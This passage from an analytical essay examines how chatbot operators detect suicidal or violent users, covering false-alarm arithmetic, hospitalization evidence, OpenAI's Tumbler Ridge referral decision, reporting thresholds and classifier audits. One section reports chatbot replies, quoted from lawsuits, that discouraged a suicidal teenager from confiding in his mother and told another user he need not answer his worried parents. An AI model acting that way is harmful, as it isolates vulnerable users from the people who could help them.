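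Chatbot users have told researchers that refusals and referrals can feel shaming or intrusive, and one said she had switched products. Neither Tang and colleagues nor Varadarajan and colleagues measured whether people disclosed less after a notice. The claim that they do disclose less is inferred from clinics, where patients fear being hospitalized, so it is more convincing for reports to relatives or the authorities than for hotline notices. A psychologist whom Tang and colleagues interviewed described clients whose reaction to such a report was, "Now, I'm not going to tell you anything". A therapist may be able to rebuild that trust over the following months, which a chatbot may not have the chance to do.

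An operator could test for deterrence by giving randomly chosen groups of users different thresholds and comparing how many people in each group later disclose suicidal thoughts. It would also have to count the users who leave.

### Samaritans Radar

In late October 2014 the British suicide prevention charity Samaritans launched Radar, a free web app that searched the tweets of a user's friends for words and phrases suggesting distress. When it found some, it emailed the user a link to the tweet and advice on how to respond. The charity hoped users would notice worrying tweets they might otherwise have missed.

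Many of the people Samaritans Radar was meant to help objected to it. Samaritans itself lists complaints that the app monitored people without notifying them or asking for their consent. Critics warned that people would censor their tweets, that Twitter would become less safe for those seeking support there, and that bullies could sign up for the alerts. According to the BBC's *Samaritans pulls 'suicide watch' Radar app*, some said the app made people with mental health problems feel more vulnerable. The charity announced the app's suspension on November 7, apologized a week later and deleted all the data.

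Radar didn't run long enough to show whether people censored themselves. It was also more intrusive than a crisis referral because it alerted someone else, and the person who wrote the tweet might never find out. It was more like a chatbot that contacts a parent or friend. Still, people objected to Radar even though they knew others could read their tweets, and chatbot users may expect considerably more privacy.

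### When a flag leads to a hospital

Unlike a hotline notice, a call to a user's family or the emergency services can start the process of putting the user in a hospital, as some of the school alerts in Florida did. The best recent evidence suggests that a hospital stay may harm people whose danger is uncertain rather than protect them, which gives more weight to patients' fear of hospital.

In *A Danger to Self and Others*, Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy (2025) studied 16,630 people in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whom doctors first evaluated for involuntary hospitalization between June 2014 and the end of 2023. Doctors decided to hospitalize 78% of them. Because doctors try to admit the patients in most danger, a simple comparison of admitted and released patients would be misleading.

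The researchers instead relied on the chance assignment of patients to doctors. Patients usually see whichever emergency doctor is free next, and some doctors hospitalize many more people than others do. The hospitalization rate was 64% for doctors at the 5th percentile and 93% for those at the 95th. If similar patients fare worse after seeing a doctor who admits more people, hospitalization is the likely reason. This method measures the effect only on borderline patients, whom some doctors would admit and others would release. They made up about 43% of the sample.

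| Borderline patients, within three months | If released | Added by hospitalization |
|---|---|---|
| Died by suicide or overdose | 1.1% | 1.0 percentage point |
| Charged with a violent crime | 3.3% | 2.6 percentage points |

Hospitalizing 1,000 such people would therefore lead to about ten more deaths and 26 more people facing violent crime charges. (One passage of the paper attaches these increases to a rise of only ten points in a doctor's admission rate. That would make the effects more than ten times as large, which is incompatible with the paper's main finding that the risks nearly double.)

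Emanuel and colleagues suggest that a hospital stay destabilizes people's lives. Earnings fell by $1,128, or 19%, in the following quarter, and more people who had not recently used a homeless shelter entered one. Hospitalization did not meaningfully change how many patients used outpatient care or took their medication.

The paper's findings are preliminary, come from one county, and combine suicides with overdoses. They are not evidence against admitting people whom every doctor would admit. The county hospitalizes an unusually large share of the people it evaluates, so its borderline patients may be less ill than those elsewhere.

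None of these people came to hospital because of a chatbot's flag. But if an operator lowered the threshold for contacting emergency services, many of the additional people would presumably be doubtful cases, for whom the study's warning is most relevant. Emanuel and colleagues found no significant harm from the evaluation itself, including the journey to the hospital, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule it out. The harm, if any, to someone who is wrongly flagged, evaluated and sent home is therefore still unknown.

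### Health data created by guesswork

Every flag is also a guess about a user's mental health. Hanson writes that such inferences count as protected health data under Washington's My Health My Data Act and Connecticut's data privacy law, which heavily restrict how companies may process them. An operator covered by either state's chatbot law will have to work out how to make the inferences it requires without breaching that state's privacy law.

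A wrong guess creates sensitive data about a person who never had the condition. In the earlier example, the classifier flagged 1,141 of 100,000 users, and 999 of the resulting records would be false. Those users might never learn that the records exist, and so never ask anyone to correct them.

Deleting the records quickly would protect users, but the operator would lose some of its evidence that it had complied with the law. It would also find it harder to recognize when a user keeps showing warning signs, which Oregon and Georgia require it to act on. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that duties like California's make operators more likely to keep chat logs and draw sensitive conclusions about users.

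*AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) describes the same conflict from the user's side. People expect privacy when they disclose suicidal thoughts, but preventing suicide often requires sharing the information. These sources identify a risk but do not document harm to particular users. Varadarajan and colleagues' participants did, however, rate honesty about the limits of privacy 4.34 out of 5 for importance, higher than emotional warmth.

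### Who receives the false alarms

An average false-alarm rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose that 10% of harmless users often talk about feeling miserable, and that the classifier wrongly flags 5% of this group each week, compared with 1% of other harmless users. The overall specificity is still 98.6%, but this group receives 36% of the false alarms. If errors are independent from week to week, 93% of the group will get at least one wrong notice in a year.

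The Reddit screening system described earlier gives good reason to expect such a gap, because it often flagged supposedly safe posts from communities for people with depression or anxiety. People who have learned in therapy to describe their feelings plainly could therefore receive more notices than people who never mention theirs.

The evidence on language and culture is thinner. A classifier trained mostly on one dialect may flag a figure of speech that is harmless in another, but how much this changes false-alarm rates is an open question. Nepal and colleagues, for example, tested chatbots only in English. In Tang and colleagues' interviews, the user who had been discussing a prayer blamed "Western normative frameworks" for the reply she received. A disabled user said stock advice to take a walk outside could cause more distress.

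Stronger responses to flags can add to any inequality in the flags themselves. In the Allegheny County study, Black people accounted for 28% of the evaluations but 13.5% of the county's population. A chatbot operator therefore cannot assume that the system receiving its reports affects all groups equally. The difference does not show that the reports about Black people were mistaken, and no classifier was involved.

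### The case for accepting false alarms

Research on screening has generally found that asking people about suicide does not increase suicidal thinking. Most of that research concerns questions from clinicians and researchers, so it doesn't prove that automatic notices are harmless, but it weakens the common worry that raising the subject might put the idea in someone's head. The earlier study of search-engine notices also found no sign of harm.

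Many users want chatbots to detect a crisis. Participants in Varadarajan and colleagues' study rated this 4.16 out of 5 for importance. In Ajmani and colleagues' survey of people who had used AI during a mental health crisis, 52.8% had never tried a helpline. A notice could at least introduce some of them to one.

Misses can be fatal. *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026) analyzes conversations quoted in lawsuits over the deaths of ChatGPT users. Adam Raine, the California teenager whose parents sued OpenAI, wrote that he wanted to tell his mother how he felt, and the chatbot replied that it was "honestly wise to avoid opening up to your mother". When another user, Shamblin, discussed his parents' concern for him, ChatGPT emphasized that he did not have to reply to their messages.

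These extracts come from one side of a legal dispute, and a hotline notice might not have changed what happened. But they show that a user who avoids detection may be alone with a chatbot that gives dangerous advice, rather than in a safe place to talk. A family that has lost someone this way could reasonably think that one notice that worked would easily justify thousands of unwanted ones.

### Making a false alarm less harmful

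An operator can reduce the harm false alarms do to users without raising its threshold for flagging. Participants in Tang and colleagues' study wanted chatbots to explain their limits at the start and to ask what a user meant before refusing to continue. Therapists similarly tell new patients which disclosures would oblige the therapist to act. If a flag only brings up a phone number, users who know this have less to fear.

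The wording may matter too. One participant preferred a chatbot that said it was still learning how to discuss a subject over one that implied she had done something wrong. Varadarajan and colleagues suggest asking users what makes it hard to contact another person and explaining what the proposed contact would involve. For the respondent whose husband had Alzheimer's disease, finding someone to look after him might help more than getting the hotline number again.

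## Reporting users to the police

Operators consider calling the police mainly when a user seems to be planning to hurt someone else. Far fewer users plan to hurt others than have suicidal thoughts, so even an excellent classifier will raise many false alarms for each real case it finds. A wrong report can do much more harm than a needless hotline notice, because it can end in an arrest or a shooting. But a miss can lead to many deaths, as one did in Canada in February 2026.

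### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a 17-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), she had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days, and about a dozen employees debated whether to act. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. A spokesperson later said her activity had not met the company's threshold, a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*.

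She opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public. On February 10, 2026, she killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and a staff member at her former school, and then herself.

Two weeks later OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. People had reviewed the account after the system detected it, to decide whether it broke the company's rules and whether to refer it to the police. They "did not identify credible and imminent planning". In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the authorities, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town OpenAI failed to alert police* (2026).

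The victims' lawyers give a different account of the review in thirty lawsuits filed in September, which Bond (2026) describes in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*. They allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat "against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that the team responsible for public relations and policy overruled them. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denied that public relations played any part and said the executive accused of overruling the investigators was not involved.

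In either version of events, the classifier flagged the right person in June 2025, eight months before the attack. The failure came later, when people decided what to do about the flag. A more sensitive classifier would not have changed that decision, although it might have helped with the second account. O'Leary's promise to reassess the automated systems' thresholds periodically is sensible, but it mostly concerns a stage that had worked.

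The ban may have made things worse in one respect, because OpenAI lost track of a user it had just identified as dangerous. At the time, it had few options between banning her and calling the police, but it has since added one. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that since July 2026, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts if it deactivates their child's account over violence.

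### How OpenAI decides whom to report

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the company's current process. Classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and other tools flag accounts or conversations. Trained staff then read the flagged activity in context, including the surrounding conversation and the user's behavior over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case.

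Staff investigate a small share of cases more deeply, using structured criteria to assess the risk, and can consult mental health and behavioral experts. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Users can appeal a ban, but the post describes no way to challenge a police referral, which a user might learn about only when an officer arrives.

The wording of the threshold has barely changed since June 2025, but OpenAI applies it differently. O'Leary wrote that the criteria had become more flexible because a user might not discuss "the target, means, and timing" of an attack with ChatGPT. She wrote that OpenAI would refer the banned account to the police under the new criteria. She said the change happened "several months ago", and Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that the company did not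 give an exact date.

Dropping the requirement for a target, a weapon and a date will surely catch more people who are really planning violence, since few would tell a chatbot all three. It will also catch more people who are just angry, or who write violent fiction that reads like a real account. The company has in effect broadened its definition of a case, which affects recall and precision in the same way as broadening the definition of suicidal ideation.

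Requiring imminence is also awkward because it will miss people whose plans are months away, especially if the operator bans them and stops reading their messages. US prosecutors have charged an American man with conspiring in the attack, and allege that he and the attacker discussed preparations from November 2025 until the day of the attack. If the planning only became specific then, reviewers could have been right in June that nothing was imminent, even though the user would later kill eight people.

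### One planner in a million

Nobody knows how many ChatGPT users are planning serious violence. Suppose one in a million is, and a classifier has a recall of 99% and a specificity of 99.99%. It would wrongly flag 0.01% of harmless users, compared with 1% for the classifier in the earlier suicide example. The table shows the results for 800 million users.

| | Planners | Other users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
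| Flagged | 792 | 80,000 | 80,792 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 799,919,200 | 799,919,208 |
| Total | 800 | 799,999,200 | 800,000,000 |

The classifier raises about 100 false alarms for every planner it finds, a precision of just under 1%. If only one user in ten million were a planner, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms for every planner it found.

For half of the detector's flags to be right, its specificity would have to be about 99.9999%. To show this, by the rule of three, an operator would need to test it on about three million harmless users without a false alarm. No vendor is likely to have a labeled test set that large.

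Human review is more practical here than in the suicide example, because the assumed false-alarm rate is 100 times lower. Reviewers would have about 81,000 conversations to read each week instead of about nine million, and even at half an hour each, 1,000 people could read them all in that time. If the reviewers recognized 90% of planners and dismissed 98% of the false alarms, as in the earlier example, they would refer 713 planners and 1,600 harmless people to the police. For nine in ten of the people they referred to be planners, they would have to dismiss 99.9% of the false alarms.

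Reviewers would find it hard to tell from a stranger's text whether that person will commit violence. Someone who only fantasizes about shooting a former boss may type the same sentences as someone who will do it, and people who only fantasize are presumably much more common.

Some people will think that stopping a massacre is well worth 100 needless police visits. To apply the threshold rule to that view, suppose that stopping one attack is worth 1,000 needless visits. If a report always enabled the police to stop the attack, the operator should report anyone whose probability of being a planner was above 0.1%, so it could forward every flag without reading it. But if the police would stop only one attack in ten, reporting a planner is worth only 100 needless visits, and the threshold rises to about 1%, slightly above the probability that a flagged user is a planner.

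The case for reporting depends heavily on what the police can do with a report. They usually can't arrest someone for a disturbing conversation, but they can talk to the person and the family, and in some places remove guns. The best argument for involving them is that they can also check their own records.

In the example, a flag multiplies the odds that a user is a planner by 9,900 (99% ÷ 0.01%). If police records place someone in a group where one person in 10,000 is a planner, rather than one in a million, the same flag raises the probability to about 50%. This assumes that the records and the flag are independent evidence, which they won't quite be. Still, an operator that sees only the conversation may be unable to tell a real threat from an idle one, while an officer who knows that the user has access to guns and a history of violence has much more evidence for judging the threat.

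The RCMP did have such information in Tumbler Ridge. Officers had responded to several mental health calls about the attacker, and had once seized guns from the home and later returned them to their owner. A report from OpenAI might have made them take the danger more seriously, or they might have visited once more and left.

### What one known attacker can show

British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026, asserting that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*). That may be true, but it doesn't mean that a lower threshold for reporting users would have been a good rule, because a rule applies to every account that looks the same, and the public has heard about only one of them.

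Suppose OpenAI's reviewers saw ten accounts like this one in 2025, and the other nine belonged to people who never hurt anybody. Reporting all ten would have had a precision of 10%, which many people would accept. If the reviewers saw 5,000 such accounts and only this one belonged to an attacker, the precision would have been 0.02%. The news coverage of the attack would have been the same in both cases. OpenAI could count those accounts, but it has not published a figure.

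Hindsight also makes the evidence seem clearer than it was. A reader who knows what happened will see intent in every message, but the reviewers in June 2025 had to judge those messages alongside similar ones from people who turned out to be writing a screenplay.

O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would report the account today has the same weakness. By this account, the new criteria would catch the one attacker they were tested on. A rule that caught only one attacker in 20 would still have a 5% chance of passing that test, and the test gives no information about false alarms. If OpenAI changed the criteria before the attack, as the letter implies, it did not tailor them to this case. But the people who judged that the account would now qualify already knew who had owned it.

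None of this excuses the original decision. Requiring evidence of a specific plan was a questionable rule even before anyone died, and one case is enough to show that a rule can fail and how badly. But a legislator can't determine from one case where to set the new threshold.

### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI announced on October 30, 2026, that it had made more than 200 law enforcement referrals between July and September. That is about 15 a week. Over the whole quarter, it is roughly one referral for every four million weekly ChatGPT users, based on the figure of 800 million users from a year earlier. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no breakdown by country or type of threat, no number of arrests or charges, and no figure for any earlier quarter.

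The number is small compared with the 126,597 reports of child abuse material that OpenAI sent to NCMEC in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. In the same six months, OpenAI received only 28 emergency requests from governments for user data, so it now seems to contact the police about urgent dangers far more often than they contact it. Anthropic also reportedly made police referrals in the autumn of 2026.

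OpenAI said its referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". Some may well have saved lives. Without data on outcomes, nobody outside the company can calculate the referrals' precision, and a rise in their number could also mean that the company had started reporting more harmless people. Recall is even harder to calculate, because it requires knowing how many users were planning violence.

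The company linked to two news stories as evidence, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and the other about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. The authorities accuse the farmer of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. According to Rijo, OpenAI alerted the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on August 13 with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty.

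Those dates put his arrest around June 20, so OpenAI must have reported him before the third quarter began. His case, the better documented of its two examples, is therefore not one of the 200.

It is also hard to say whether that referral was right. OpenAI may have saved the boy's life, but if the man was not about to kill his son, he needlessly lost nearly two months of his life. A successful intervention prevents the attack that would have shown the referral was right. Arrests are a poor measure of whether a referral was right, since the police can arrest an innocent person, and a visit that ends without an arrest can still persuade somebody to give up a plan. Even so, an operator could ask the police whether they found a weapon, a named target or any preparation, and publish the totals.

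OpenAI has promised to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and another every six months after that. It says the report will include data on how well its safeguards work. Rijo notes that the company has not committed to publishing referral counts by country or the number of accounts it bans.

### A common threshold

British Columbia's premier, David Eby, wants the Canadian government to set a minimum reporting threshold that every company must follow. Global News reports that he said companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds", especially when they face no apparent consequences for missing them. At the time of the attack, Canadian privacy law did not require private companies to report troubling behavior to the police.

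Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, says in Bond's article that the only people examining the safety systems are those who make money from them. A legal threshold would help with this even if it were no better than OpenAI's own. If the law had clearly specified when to call the police, a dozen employees would have had less to debate, and any executive who wanted to interfere out of worry about publicity would have had less room to do so.

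A common threshold would have to describe what the user has said or done rather than set a classifier score, because a score of 0.8 means different things in different systems. People would have to apply the description, so two companies could follow the same rule and report very different numbers of people. Clinicians' judgments also differ when they rate the severity of suicidal messages.

The penalties in a reporting law would matter as much as its wording. As with crisis referrals, a company fined only for misses would report whenever it was in doubt, and the police might overlook the strong reports among thousands of weak ones. German prosecutors already have to read many reports about people who have done nothing wrong.

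The legal scholar Emily Laidlaw has advised drafting any duty to report users to the police narrowly, and the arithmetic supports her advice. A law that required companies to report "concerning" conversations about violence would cover crime novelists, history students and many teenagers. If Parliament put a duty that broad into Bill C-34, the digital safety bill now before it, courts could well ask whether it was overbroad.

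But the narrowest sensible rule would require a report only when there is a credible plan, a likely victim and some sign that the attack is close. That resembles the rule under which OpenAI decided not to call the RCMP, so it might not require a report in a similar case. A legislature could reduce this problem by requiring a report when a user describes a specific plan, permitting one when trained reviewers have serious grounds for concern, and protecting the company from liability for a careful decision either way. In the permitted cases the company would still choose its own threshold, which Eby objects to, so it would at least have to publish how it chose.

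### What therapists have to do

Courts may create a duty to report before legislators do. In *British Columbia is suing OpenAI*, kylaleelawyer says the province's legal theory is new and faces real obstacles. The closest established duty is the one many American therapists have to protect people their patients threaten.

Therapists' legal duty to protect people their patients threaten comes from a killing in California. In 1969 a patient told a psychologist at the University of California that he intended to kill a woman the psychologist could easily have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain the patient. They detained him, decided he seemed rational and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and about two months later the patient killed her. In 1976 the state's supreme court ruled that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient is seriously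 dangerous must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

California's legislature later narrowed the therapist's liability to serious threats of physical violence against a "reasonably identifiable" victim. Canadian law is similar, but it permits disclosure rather than imposing a general duty. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada allowed a psychiatrist to break confidentiality where there was a clear and imminent risk of death or serious injury to an identifiable person or group. A school might count as such a group.

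These rules show that a confidential relationship can survive a narrow exception for violence, but they fit chatbots badly. A therapist sees perhaps a few dozen patients, knows their names and histories, and can use the rest of the session to find out whether a threat is serious. An operator has hundreds of millions of users, many of whom it could not identify with confidence. The rules also require an identifiable victim, which excludes most of the people OpenAI's looser criteria are meant to catch, because they have not named anyone.

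A duty to warn may also increase the violence it is meant to prevent. Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, compared American states that adopted such laws at different times and found that mandatory duties increased homicides by about 5%. Patients with violent thoughts may have stopped mentioning them, or therapists may have avoided such patients. This is a single study of state averages, and other differences between the states could explain part of the result. If the finding is right, a law requiring chatbots to report users could make people less likely to reveal violent thoughts, just as notices might silence suicidal users.

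And the police did know about Tarasoff's killer. The psychologist made the call, and it didn't save her.

### When the police arrive

OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, according to TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*. OpenAI's April 2026 policy likewise mentions the police only for harm to others. Facebook, by contrast, asked emergency services to check on suicidal users.

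In a welfare check, police officers visit someone to see whether they are safe. The argument for these checks is that a person who has already taken an overdose needs help within minutes and cannot call a hotline if they are unconscious. In many places, the police are also the only service that will come at three in the morning.

Police officers sometimes kill the person they came to help. The Washington Post counted 178 people whom American police shot dead between 2019 and 2021 after someone called for help on their behalf. In February 2026 Steven Jones, a 55-year-old man in Hartford, Connecticut, called the police himself and said that he was in a mental health crisis and was going to harm himself. Several officers were asking him to calm down when another arrived. Within 30 seconds the new officer shot Jones, who was approaching with a knife. Jones died a few days later, and the mayor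 fired the officer.

The risk of any one visit is probably small, but it can't be calculated without a national count of welfare checks, and none exists. If American police made, for illustration, a million such visits a year, 178 deaths in three years would mean about one death per 17,000 visits. At that rate, forwarding all 80,000 false alarms from the earlier example would lead to the deaths of about five people who had planned no harm.

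A report of planned violence could be more dangerous than a welfare check, because the officers arrive expecting an armed attacker. In 2017 a man in California phoned the police in Wichita, Kansas, and invented a story about a shooting and hostages. When an unarmed man came to his front door, an officer shot him dead. A mistaken report from an AI company would be made in good faith, but the officers responding to it would expect much the same kind of person.

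Operators can lower this risk by being careful about what they send. The Brazilian farmer's lawyer complained that OpenAI had given investigators his client's messages without ChatGPT's replies. Those replies could show whether the farmer was using ChatGPT to write a story, or whether the chatbot had suggested the violent parts. An operator that reports a user should include both sides of the conversation, say how sure its reviewers were, and state plainly that nobody at the company has spoken to the person.

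## Auditing a detection duty

California's companion chatbot act, SB 243, requires operators to report each year, starting July 1, 2027, how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year. They must also describe their protocols for detecting suicidal ideation and for stopping the chatbot from producing responses about it. The state's Office of Suicide Prevention will post the data on its website. The referral count is the only number operators must report, and like OpenAI's total of police referrals, it doesn't show how many of the flags were correct.

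### Two operators with the same count

Suppose Operators A and B each have about 190,000 users a week, or 10 million user-weeks a year. (A user-week is one person using the chatbot in one week.) In 0.15% of those user-weeks, the user is a case. Both operators show one crisis referral in each user-week that their classifier flags, and both report 20,000 referrals.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
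| Referrals reported | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Cases | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Right flags | 14,250 | 3,000 |
| False alarms | 5,750 | 17,000 |
| Misses | 750 | 12,000 |
| Recall | 95% | 20% |
| Precision | 71% | 15% |

Operator B misses four out of five people at risk, but the two reports would contain the same number. Operator B could also truthfully advertise a specificity of 99.8%.

A change in the count from one year to the next would be just as hard to interpret, because the count could rise if the operator gained users, broadened its definition of a case or lowered its threshold. SB 243 does not require operators to report their number of users, so a reader could not rule out the first explanation from the report alone. Operator A could not add its recall to the report, because the act allows it to include "only the information listed". The act requires operators to use evidence-based methods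 for measuring suicidal ideation, but the resulting measurements are not on the list.

### What legislators removed from SB 243

An earlier version of the bill, dated July 3, 2025, went further. According to *Senate Third Reading SB 243* (Bennett, 2025), a summary for legislators, it would have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal ideation in users and how often the chatbot itself brought up the subject. Operators would also have had to have each platform audited regularly by an independent third party and publish a summary of the findings.

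TechNet and other trade groups objected that the reports and audits would add significant costs for general-purpose models without much benefit to users. In an analysis for a California Legislature committee, Bennett answered that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had systems for detecting suicidal ideation, so they presumably already counted the flags. Bennett conceded that audits would cost money but said they would keep companies from "grading their own homework".

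By September 4, legislators had dropped the audits from the bill and replaced both counts with the count of referrals. Bennett's September summary gives no reason for the change and still reprints the trade groups' complaint about the audit requirement.

Losing the count of detections mattered little, since it would also have been a count of flags, and Operators A and B would both have reported 20,000. The count of times the chatbot raised suicide would have been more useful, because it addressed the complaint that chatbots make some users worse. Losing the audits mattered most, although their stated purpose was to check compliance with the bill, and an auditor might have done that by confirming that a protocol existed. The state does not seem to have planned to check accuracy either, since its public health department expected to collect and publish the data with its existing staff.

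California has since added requirements for companion chatbots available to children, including documented risk assessments, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *Chatbot rules continue to evolve in California and Colorado*.

### How to audit a classifier

An auditor who wanted to tell Operator A from Operator B could do it in five steps:

1. Write down the definition of a case and the unit to count, before anyone sees results.
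2. Draw a random sample of flagged user-weeks. The share that are cases is an estimate of precision.
3. Draw a random sample of unflagged user-weeks. Any cases in it are misses.
4. Mix the two samples and have at least two trained reviewers label them without knowing what the classifier flagged.
5. Multiply each case the reviewers find by the number of user-weeks it represents, then calculate recall.

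The auditor should draw the samples, and only after the period has ended, so that the operator can't prepare for them. Reviewers shouldn't know which messages the classifier flagged, because that knowledge makes them more likely to see a crisis in an ambiguous message. A second reviewer should confirm every case, since a few wrong labels can outnumber the real misses.

Many operators will be tempted to skip the third step. Suppose an auditor reads 500 of Operator B's 20,000 flagged user-weeks and no unflagged ones. Reviewers find 75 cases, which gives the correct precision of 15%. But the classifier flagged all 75, so its recall appears to be 100%. The 12,000 people it missed are in the 9.98 million unflagged user-weeks, which nobody reviewed. Medical researchers call this *verification bias*, which occurs when only patients who test positive get the more thorough examination that would show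 whether the test was right.

Suppose the auditor also reads 20,000 of the unflagged user-weeks and finds 24 cases. Adding up the cases would give a recall of 76% (75 of 99), which is still far too high, because the auditor read one in 40 of the flagged user-weeks but only one in 499 of the others. After weighting to correct for these different sampling rates, the 75 cases represent 3,000 people and the 24 represent about 12,000, so recall is 20%.

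### How much reviewers have to read

Precision is cheap to measure. About 385 flagged user-weeks are enough to estimate it to within five percentage points, whatever its value. Recall is expensive, because the sample has to contain enough cases. For a recall of about 90% and a margin of five points, the standard formula is

cases needed = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 138

Using 1.96 makes the margin hold in 95% of samples. At a base rate of 0.15%, an auditor would have to draw about 92,000 user-weeks at random to find 138 cases. At five minutes per user-week, one reviewer would need almost 7,700 hours, or nearly four years of full-time work. Having a second reviewer read the same user-weeks would double the total hours.

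The auditor can cut this by sampling more heavily where cases are likely. Suppose Operator C also has 10 million user-weeks and 15,000 cases, and its classifier has 90% recall and 99% specificity. Most of the cases it misses will probably have scores just below the threshold. The auditor divides the user-weeks into three bands by score and reads a different share of each.

| Score band | User-weeks | Cases | Reviewed | Cases found | User-weeks each one represents |
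|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 113,350 | 13,500 | 1,000 | 119 | 113 |
| Just below the threshold | 300,000 | 1,400 | 4,000 | 19 | 75 |
| All lower scores | 9,586,650 | 100 | 30,000 | 0 | 320 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 15,000 | 35,000 | 138 | |

The weighted estimate of recall is 90%, with a plausible range of roughly 82% to 94%. This is almost as precise as an estimate from the simple random sample would be, and it requires well under half the reading.

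Most of the remaining work is in the lowest band, where reviewers read 30,000 user-weeks and will most likely find nothing. The auditor cannot safely skip this reading. If reviewers read only 10,000 user-weeks and found no cases, the band could still contain about 2,900 missed cases, and recall could be as low as 76%.

The classifier may also give a suicidal message a very low score because it fails to recognize a phrase, and the auditor reads the smallest share of messages in that score band. An auditor can catch some of these messages by running a second, independent model over the unflagged conversations and reading the ones it selects.

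### The audit of Ash

Stamatis and colleagues used a second language model in this way in their January 2026 audit of 20,000 conversations with the mental health chatbot Ash. Ash's safety classifier can display a banner with crisis resources, and the chatbot itself can also give a hotline number. The second model rated each conversation four times, and psychologists read those that it had flagged and the classifier had not.

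| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Judge runs needed for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Judge flagged | 576 | 224 |
| Classifier flagged these too | 300 | 156 |
| Psychologists read | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed cases the classifier had missed | 45 | 35 |
| Cases left without crisis resources | 3 | 0 |

The classifier therefore missed at least 80 cases, but in 77 of them the chatbot itself provided crisis resources. An audit of only the classifier would have recorded 80 failures, and an audit of only what users received would have recorded three. A regulator needs both numbers, because the chatbot might provide crisis resources less reliably after the next model update.

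All three failures involved self-harm without suicidal intent. One user wrote an ambiguous "SH" at the end of a session. Another promised the chatbot they would contact a person but did not receive a hotline number until two sessions later. The third, mentioned earlier, had received crisis resources the week before and later told the company that the urge to self-harm had gone away after the conversation.

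The team reports this as a failure rate of 0.38%, or three of the 800 conversations that the judge flagged. But the psychologists found no risk in 264 of those conversations, and a failure rate should include only conversations in which the person needed help.

To check the judge, psychologists read a random sample of 600 conversations without knowing what either system had flagged. They found six cases. At the stricter setting, the judge had flagged all six and five others, a precision of 6 in 11. The chatbot had provided crisis resources in all six.

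This small sample raises a doubt about the classifier. If every conversation that both the judge and the classifier flagged was a case, the classifier found 456 of 536 cases, a recall of 85%. But six cases in 600 suggests only about 200 in all 20,000 conversations, and if the classifier missed 80 of those, its recall was about 60%. Six cases are too few for a precise estimate, and the true total could plausibly be as high as 430, but recall would still be only 81%. Many of the 456 may have been false alarms, since the psychologists did not routinely read them. Or psychologists reading conversations that a model had already picked out may have been more likely to see a case than those who were blinded.

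### The rule of three

The team found no failures among the 600 conversations and used the rule of three to conclude that the true failure rate was probably no higher than 0.5%. The rule estimates how high the failure rate could plausibly be when a sample contains no failures. If failures occur in a share *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing none in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For 600 conversations, 3 ÷ *n* is 0.5%.

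Only 1% of the conversations were cases, so if failures made up 0.5% of all conversations, the upper limit, half of the people at risk would have received no help. The limit is similar when calculated from the six cases alone, since six successes out of six are compatible with a failure rate as high as 46%.

The team also gives a tighter estimate of 3 to 5.5 failures in the whole 20,000. This assumes that the chatbot fails no more often in cases the judge misses than in those it catches. The assumption may not hold, because both are language models and wording that confuses one may well confuse the other.

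To show that no more than 5% of cases go without help, an auditor would need to find about 60 cases, all of which received help. Finding that many would mean reading 6,000 random conversations at Ash's base rate, or 40,000 user-weeks at a base rate of 0.15%.

### How far to trust the Ash audit

Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, and the company helped fund the research of a fifth. The study included only users who had agreed to share their data for research, and the transcripts are not public. The authors made the judge's rule stricter for the December batch because the September rule had produced more false flags than the psychologists could keep reading. December's perfect result is therefore partly due to a narrower search. The stricter rule probably missed few failures, since the judge had flagged all three September failures at least three times.

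The company's role in the audit is a reason for an outsider to repeat it, but the results are still worth considering. The team published its failures and its judge's modest precision, and few operators have published either.

### Simulated users and seeded tests

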